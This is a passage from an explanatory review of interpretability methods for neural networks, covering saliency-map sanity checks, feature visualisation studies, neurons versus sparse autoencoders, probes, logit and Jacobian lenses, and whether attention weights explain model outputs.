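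They ran the test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance, and two measures of visual similarity. Plain gradients changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM, which shows a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Guided backpropagation showed no change, however much of the network they randomised. They don't list the deconvnet among their methods, but Nie and colleagues' pictures from the random VGG-16 suggest that it would have done badly too.

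Some methods, including one that multiplies the gradient by the input pixel by pixel, gave mixed results. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible in this method's maps after several rounds of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because of the multiplication. In a digit image with a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is.

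In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant to the network's output. Adebayo and colleagues compare maps like this to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. An edge detector's output can look like a plausible explanation, since people often expect a network to use the edges of an object.

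### Replies to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the test. A digit image contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. We therefore learn little about the method when the two maps are similar.

They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ, and guided backpropagation passed. In one task, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the one from the first group of classes. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both photographs for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning.

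This fits reasonably well with Nie and colleagues' account. If fine-tuning made the convolutional layers stop responding to baboons, the baboon would drop out of a partially recovered image. This suggests that guided backpropagation can show which parts of an image get through the convolutional layers, even if it can't show why the network chose a particular class. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a useful map has to depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart, because both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass it on well-chosen tasks.

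Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One of the usual similarity measures depends on how much two maps vary together, so a method that output new random noise each time would score almost perfectly. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

They also object that randomising the top of a network changes less than one might expect. Features that the lower layers don't respond to stay irrelevant whatever happens above them, and strong activations are likely to keep contributing strongly even through random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. An accurate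 map should have stayed similar too, so a randomisation test can give an accurate method a worse score.

Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by taking the 30 regions that each map marked as most important, replacing them one after another with blurred copies, and measuring how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it shows nothing about the network. However, they acknowledge that the blurred images are unlike anything in the training data. Marking the edges of the main object may also be a good way to find regions that matter, whichever network is being explained. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check for whether the weights affect the map at all.

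The result may also depend on the kind of data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the checks on text and found that the conclusions from images don't directly transfer.

Researchers have since designed methods with the test in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the gradient-times-input method so that the outline of the input disappears when the network has trained on random labels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image transformer and reported that the maps changed a great deal after randomisation. Guided backpropagation still has a good reputation despite the criticism. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, credits it with better interpretability because its pictures are sharper, and counts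 high-resolution maps among the main strengths of both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, though if Nie and colleagues are right, much of that sharpness comes from reproducing the input image.

### Pictures made by optimising an input

A visualisation can avoid depending on a photograph by starting from random pixels, as Erhan and colleagues did in activation maximisation. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that this method avoids the problem they found, because no photograph fixes the switches in advance and they change as the image does.

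Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to whole classes. They looked for the image I that maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c(I) is the raw score for class c and λ sets how strongly the second term penalises large pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the class probability because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall.

Simple versions of the method produce noisy images. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published a version that became widely used and produces much more natural images. It relies on regularisers, extra terms and adjustments that steer the search towards images with natural-looking structure. They make the images easier to interpret, but people choose the regularisers, so part of what one sees again comes from outside the network. An image made for the highest possible activation could also miss a second pattern that activates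 the unit at, say, 70% of the maximum.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured whether these images help people predict what a unit does. They showed ten participants nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the map strongly. The example images came from Olah and colleagues' method in some trials and were photographs from ImageNet in others.

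People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the same set-up gave 72% and 91%, so the gap grew. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps the researchers had picked as easy to interpret did not give significantly better results than random ones.

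Photographs may have an unfair advantage here because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That seems right for this purpose, but optimised images might still be better at showing what *causes* an activation. Dogs' eyes usually appear together with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. An optimised image should, in principle, contain only the part the unit responds to.

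Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this second claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. They recruited 323 people online and gave each one kind of example image, or none.

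| Example images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of optimised images and photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The optimised images helped, but no more than photographs did, and people who saw no examples were already right 60% of the time. The blurred photographs resemble what Zeiler and Fergus wanted from their projections. Each had one important patch left sharp and the rest blurred, which directly showed people where to look, but these photographs gave no clear advantage over plain ones.

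Both experiments measure how well people can use the pictures, not whether the pictures are accurate. An accurate picture could be too strange to interpret, and several of Borowski and colleagues' participants found the optimised images exhausting to understand. Geirhos, who worked on both studies, later showed with other colleagues that people can deliberately make optimised pictures misleading. Neither experiment could detect such manipulation, because both used an ordinary network.

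## What does each layer of a language model learn?

The methods for image networks all produce a picture, because people can look at an image network's input. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, so there are no pixels to project back to. Optimising an input doesn't solve this, since small adjustments to an embedding usually produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

Another problem is that, after a few layers, a strong activation at the fifth token may have little to do with that token. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, point out that a convolutional unit receives input from one patch of an image, whereas an attention layer can draw on the whole text at every position. For text classifiers, Hou and Castanon computed Grad-CAM scores at a hidden layer, used a language model's output layer to translate the vector at each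 position into a mixture of vocabulary tokens, and shared out the scores among the input tokens in that mixture. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens reduced the classifiers' performance more than deleting the tokens that other methods selected.

Researchers have mostly studied the layers of language models by collecting text that activates a single neuron, training classifiers on a layer's activations, or passing those activations directly to the output layer, skipping the layers in between.

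### Text that activates a neuron

Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream at a position, then adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number back to the stream. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token and print the passages around the highest values. A person or another language model then describes what the neuron seems to respond to. Zeiler and Fergus similarly showed the nine image patches that most strongly activated a feature map, but they also projected those activations back to pixels.

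The description of a neuron depends on the collection of texts used to produce it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 (cited in Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on lists of dates and 9 on song titles. In an encyclopaedia full of dates, its top passages would all be dates, and in a collection of music reviews they would mostly be song titles. A description based on either collection would be accurate for those texts but wrong as an account of the neuron, which responds to both dates and song titles.

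Many neurons also seemed polysemantic, with top passages that had nothing in common. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when Anthropic's researchers rated neurons from a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by having several features share the same ones. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate changes whenever any of the three features is active, so it looks polysemantic.

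The dot product of the activations with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. If the first two are active together, their readings drop to 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions a network needs to store m features. If at most k features are active at once and a dot product has to recover each of them approximately, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and no scheme can do much better. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while doubling k takes about four times as many dimensions. If the readout can be non-linear, k log(m/k) dimensions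 are enough. These results are about what a network could store, and don't establish what it learns to store in training.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

ĥ = Σ_i a_i v_i, with a_i = σ(k_i · h).

Here k_i determines when feature i is active, v_i is the vector it contributes, and the function σ sets most of the a_i to zero. Many versions also add bias terms. Training adjusts the vectors so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. In the two-dimensional example, a good SAE would learn the three directions and rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as the second feature alone. Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) used one with about 32,000 features for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries.

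SAE features were much easier to describe than neurons. Anthropic's median feature scored 12 on the rubric where the median neuron scored 0. But researchers usually describe features, like neurons, by collecting top-activating text, so the description still depends on the dataset. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) adds that this text shows when a feature is active, but not how the model's computation would change without that feature.

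### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped make the original case for superposition, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for it. In one early example, the image network InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged.

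Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. These numbers depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as the neuron's job expanding to related text, but someone who saw only the passages that activated it most at the end of training might call it polysemantic.

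Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a neuron for Colorado is inactive on most random text, and even a vague description such as "American places" might be enough to tell the two apart. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

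Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", which is right for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. John doesn't appear in the automatic description of the neuron's inputs. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

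Part of the dispute is about what "polysemantic" should mean. The John neuron is polysemantic if we look at its inputs, but not if we look at its output.

Researchers also disagree about how many neurons one has to study. This matters because readable neurons are less helpful if every prediction depends on a huge number of them. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they tested, and the model's loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

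The dataset problem also remains. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in untested situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not help much there.

Even if most neurons are readable, the residual stream would still have superposition. The larger gpt-oss model has about 70 times as many vocabulary tokens as entries in its residual stream, so the directions that promote those tokens can't all be perpendicular. Attention heads also read from and write to this stream without using MLP neurons, which is one reason researchers still use SAEs to explain attention. The choice may matter less for practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. The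 chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### Training a probe on every layer

A probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations, like the ones Zeiler and Fergus trained on each layer of their image network. To probe a language model for tense, for example, researchers train probes on different layers' activations at verbs labelled by tense, then compare how well the probes do on new sentences.

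Much of the early work studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Hou and Castanon report that Rogers and colleagues surveyed 150 papers and concluded that the lower layers contain the most information about word order, the middle layers contain syntactic information, and the final layers are the most specific to the task.

Li and Subramani (2026) report in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that information about inflection, such as tense and number, remains available across the layers of modern language models. Information about which word is at a position fades as the model replaces it with representations that help with prediction. This is less orderly than each layer finishing one kind of analysis and passing it on. A peak in a probe's accuracy therefore shows where the information is easiest to read, and other layers may contain it too.

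A probe can decode information that the model didn't compute or doesn't use, as in Joshi and colleagues' refusal example. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could learn to recognise each word and assign its usual part of speech, even if the model never worked it out. The model may also store information that later layers ignore.

There is also a geometric reason for caution. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). The ideal probe for "cat" is (1, −0.75), because its dot product with "cat" is 1 and with "happy" is 0. This probe reads the cat feature perfectly but points in a different direction from it. The ideal probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25), so an experimenter who added the cat probe's vector to the activations to strengthen the cat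 feature would also lower the happy reading by 0.94.

### Reading a prediction before it is finished

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels or training. It takes the residual stream after some layer, h_ℓ, and applies the model's final steps immediately:

logits_ℓ = W_U LN(h_ℓ),

where LN is the model's final layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is h_ℓ plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens sets those later additions to zero.

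For example, in the hand-computed attention head from earlier, the residual stream at the last position of the text A B C starts as (0, 0, 1). Reading it directly as logits gives C a probability of 0.58 and A and B 0.21 each. The head then adds 2.89 in direction B, which raises the probability of B to 0.83. The lens's top token changes from C to B as the head runs, though the initial C reflects the input token at that position rather than a prediction.

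People usually draw the results for a real model as a heatmap with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Each cell shows the top predicted token and is shaded by a number such as its probability. In GPT-2, the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, as with C in the example. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It also systematically favoured some tokens over others. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model.

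Belrose and colleagues give two explanations. The later layers' additions may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out produces a vector that the output layer isn't used to. Layers may also represent the same information in different ways. Their tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix and an offset for each layer:

logits_ℓ = W_U LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the tuned lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and was better at predicting the next token. Removing the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output.

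A lens trained to predict the model's output may show an answer that the model hasn't yet computed at that layer. If activations about France usually lead to the output "Paris", training pushes the lens to output "Paris" as soon as France appears. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) therefore uses the plain logit lens, since it aims to measure how close each layer is to a readable answer, not to predict what later layers will compute.

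### Lenses that follow the later layers

The Jacobian lens is an attempt to correct for later layers without predicting their conclusions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, defines it using the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Each entry of J_ℓ measures how much a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′, averaged over many positions and a thousand texts. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), so the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

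In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently computing 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top readings changed across the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", and then to "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write. The logit lens often shows such intermediate steps too, though less reliably in earlier layers. The tuned lens tended to skip them.

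Interventions suggest that the model uses at least some of what the lens shows. When the researchers prompted the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the Soccer direction with the Rugby direction, and the model output "Rugby".

A related experiment shows that much of the information decodable from a model's activations can be irrelevant to a particular behaviour. The researchers estimated a vector for each concept by recording the activations after "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into the part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. When they scaled both parts to the same size and used each to change the model's answer, the first part brought the new answer into the top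 five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it is also poorly suited to concepts that take several tokens to express.

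Query Lens applies a similar idea to individual SAE features. When a feature adds its vector v to the residual stream, it affects the output directly, but later layers also read v and respond to it. If J₁ and J₂ describe the responses of two later blocks to small changes, the total effect on the final residual stream is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v.

The logit lens multiplies only the first term by W_U, while Query Lens multiplies the whole sum. For one layer-1 feature, the logit lens gave fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless", but Query Lens gave "Everest", "summit", "GoPro" and "film", which suggests travel documentaries. A second version of Query Lens lists input tokens that would activate the feature. A list can look coherent and still be wrong, so Lee and colleagues check whether the tokens match text that strongly activates the feature. Both versions are approximations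 for small changes around a particular input, so they may fail for large changes.

The readings from any lens fitted on text also depend on that text. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese showed different languages in the same activations, which makes it risky to use such a lens to claim that a model "thinks in English". A clear reading also doesn't identify the best place to intervene. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) applied lenses throughout their models and found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily those where changes had the most effect.

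### Early, middle and late layers

These methods have different weaknesses but give a broadly similar picture of how layers differ. Liu and Deng add evidence from weights alone by comparing each SAE feature's input vector with the model's token embeddings, to see which tokens it responds to, and its output vector with the unembedding, to see which tokens it promotes.

| Layers | Probes on BERT (Rogers and colleagues) | SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B (Liu and Deng) | Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
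|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Word order | Many features recognise particular input tokens | Little that is readable in roughly the first 38% of the depth |
| Middle | Syntax | Few features recognise input tokens, and more of them promote output tokens | Abstract concepts and intermediate results |
| Late | Task-specific information | Over half the features promote a coherent group of output tokens by the final layer | The next token, from about 92% of the depth |

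The evidence is strongest for the late layers, where all three methods find information tied to the output. Liu and Deng also tested this link in Llama and a Gemma model by removing features that seemed to promote a token. In 88–100% of paired comparisons, this changed the token's logit more than removing other features of matched size.

The early layers are harder to interpret. In the Gemma-2 models, many early features seem to promote output tokens, unlike in Llama. But Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a feature that recognises "ice" can also look like one that promotes "ice". The difference may therefore come more from the shared matrix than from what the early layers do.

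The Jacobian lens has a different problem, since a lack of readable words in the early layers could mean that the lens doesn't work there. To check this, Anthropic's researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". Without using the lens, they measured whether the activations at each layer were closer to those for one country or the other. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, they jumped to one country or the other, with little in between. This makes it more likely that the boundary reflects a real change in how the model processes its input, although the early layers could still contain concepts that the lens can't read.

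## What does a map of attention weights show?

Lenses and probes read one position at a time. They can show that a vector contains the answer "seven", but not which earlier tokens the information came from. An attention map seems like it should show this, and it is the easiest picture to make because the model already computes the attention pattern.

### From translation heatmaps to BertViz

Researchers plotted attention weights for machine translation models before transformers existed. For each word it produced, such a model assigned a weight to each word in the source sentence. A heatmap of these weights had a row for each translated word and a column for each source word, so anyone who knew both languages could check whether the largest weights linked the right words.

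To handle a transformer's many heads, Llion Jones built a tool in 2017 that draws attention as lines between tokens and superimposes the heads of a layer in different colours. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, extended it into BertViz. One of BertViz's three views, the head view, is close to Jones's design. On the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", it shows one GPT-2 head in which every word attends to the word before it. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head at once, with a row for each layer, which helps because the larger version of BERT produces 384 patterns for a single text.

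The neuron view shows how a query and a key produce an attention weight. Their dot product is a sum, q · k = Σ_m q_m k_m, and the view colours each term by its sign and size. In one GPT-2 head where attention fades with distance, the view shows that the queries are nearly the same for every token after the first, so the head's attention depends little on what the words are. It also shows that a few of the 64 terms account for most of the fading. Vig suggests that changing the neurons behind those terms could lengthen or shorten the distance over which the head attends, but doesn't test this.

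Vig also used BertViz to look for bias. When "The doctor asked the nurse a question" was followed by "She" or "He", GPT-2 continued as if "She" meant the nurse and "He" meant the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". This head plausibly contributes to the bias, but BertViz shows only queries, keys and weights, and Vig lists value vectors among the parts to add later. The visualisation therefore doesn't show what information the head moved from "nurse" to "She", or whether any of it affected the output.

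### Heads with recognisable jobs

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the 144 heads of the smaller BERT model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. BERT has no causal mask, so tokens can also attend to later ones. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator tokens that mark the end of each paragraph in the input.

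Clark and colleagues then tested whether any heads follow syntax. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root depends on one parent word, as "the" depends on "cat" in "the cat". They treated each head as a classifier that picks the word with the most attention, and compared it with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
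|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first three results are hard to explain by position alone. The fifth shows why the comparison is necessary, since always choosing the word at a fixed distance does as well as the head's 70.4%. No head did well on syntax overall, but a small trained classifier that combined the maps of all the heads with ordinary word embeddings found the right parent for 77% of words. Another head linked expressions such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, compared with 52% for matching identical main words and 69% for a rule-based system.

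A head that attends by position can appear to track syntax. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connects words in a dependency relation. The figure for the top head was 42%, but its pattern barely changed from text to text because it attends to the previous token, which is often a parent or dependent of the current one. Averaged by layer, attention followed dependencies most closely in the middle of the model, which fits the results from probes.

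### Which heads can a model do without?

A head can have a recognisable pattern without being useful. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Some heads attended to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Others followed a syntactic relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule based only on position. One first-layer head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon word.

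To find out which heads the model needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate g_h and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ Σ_h P(g_h ≠ 0).

Raising λ closes more gates. With 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed, the English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The full model scored about 30. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with just four encoder heads left. Positional and syntactic heads tended to last longest, and a model with 17 heads still had at least one for every identified function.

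This supports the idea that the recognisable heads are the important ones. However, the encoder kept training while its heads were removed, and some functions moved to the remaining heads. For example, positional heads began to follow syntax as well. The experiment therefore shows how few heads are enough after the model adapts, which may be fewer than the original model used. Models trained from random weights with the same reduced set of heads did somewhat worse than the pruned ones, so the extra heads may help during training.

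*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found a similar surplus in a simplified mathematical model, where keeping about one head per hidden feature was enough.

### Is attention an explanation?

People often use attention maps to explain a model's answer. If a classifier calls a film review negative and its attention is on "waste", they may conclude that "waste" was the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if such explanations are right, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the answer.

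They mainly tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. Theirs read in both directions and produced a vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the classifier's output was

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t),

where α_t is the attention on word t, θ is a vector of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted each word. With an LSTM, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the LSTM's correlations are lower because each h_t can contain information from the whole text,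 so attention on the vector at "waste" may partly reflect other words.

For the second test, they kept the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In the film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same answer. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the network classified a patient as diabetic, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

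Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. The network computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and shuffled or optimised the weights directly, separately for each text. This gave them a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. A typical film review in their data has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights. The weights must add up to 1 and produce one particular output, which leaves 177 directions in which they can change slightly without affecting that output.

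Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they trained networks with equal attention on every word. These did almost as well as ordinary networks on two news datasets (on one, an F1 score of 0.960 against 0.964, where 1 is perfect), so those datasets are of little use for testing whether attention explains a network's predictions. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from that alone. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less surprising.

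Their third test was to train an entire network to give the same answers as the original with different attention. Its loss for each text was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where the first term measures how far its answers are from the original network's and the second how far its attention is. This was harder than choosing weights text by text, but it worked. On all four remaining datasets, they found networks with considerably different attention and about the same accuracy.

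Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out important words, they should help this classifier too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
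| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four datasets, and the alternative weights were much worse on three of them. So attention seems to capture something about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show which words produced a particular answer, since a word could be a useful clue in general without having affected this network's output on this text.

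Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies why the model gave its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people also use the word for a plausible account, and that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They accept that their own alternative networks should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text may support several explanations and that the trained attention layer might never produce their alternative weights.

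The original weights seem to be an accurate record of one step in the computation, but weak evidence that the answer depended on that step. Neither side tested transformers, though later theoretical work found that they too can solve a single task with many different attention patterns.

### Why weight isn't contribution

In the toy head from earlier, the attention weights can change without changing the output. On the sequence B B C, the last position has a query of 2, but all three keys are 0, so it gives each token a weight of one third. The values of B and C are also 0, so the head's output would be 0 whatever the weights were.

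On A C B, the last position again gives each token an attention weight of 1/3, this time because its query is 0. But A has a value of 1, so the weighted sum is 1/3. W_O multiplies this by 3, and the head writes 1 in direction B. This raises the logit of B, even though the row of the attention map is identical to the one in the previous example, where the head moved nothing.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple repair. A head's output at position i is

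h_i = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = W_O(W_V x + b)

and b is a bias that some models add to the values. Instead of drawing A_ij, they draw the length of each term in the sum, ‖A_ij f(x_j)‖. For the toy head, this gives 0, 0, 0 on B B C and 1, 0, 0 on A C B.

In BERT, taking vector length into account mattered most for the separator token. It gets a lot of attention but contributes little, because its vectors f(x) tend to be short where its weights are large (the rank correlation was −0.69). For words other than special tokens and punctuation, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also seem to contribute less because their vectors are shorter, not because they get less attention. A word's frequency rank, where a higher rank means a rarer word, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

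Translation allowed a better check, because people had marked which German and English words correspond. In the best layer, with each source word matched to the English word the decoder had just read, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of measure, since the error rates averaged over all layers were 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with lengths.

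The lengths also don't capture direction. If one token contributes (3, 0) and another (−3, 0), both look important even though they cancel out. And a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### Following attention through several layers

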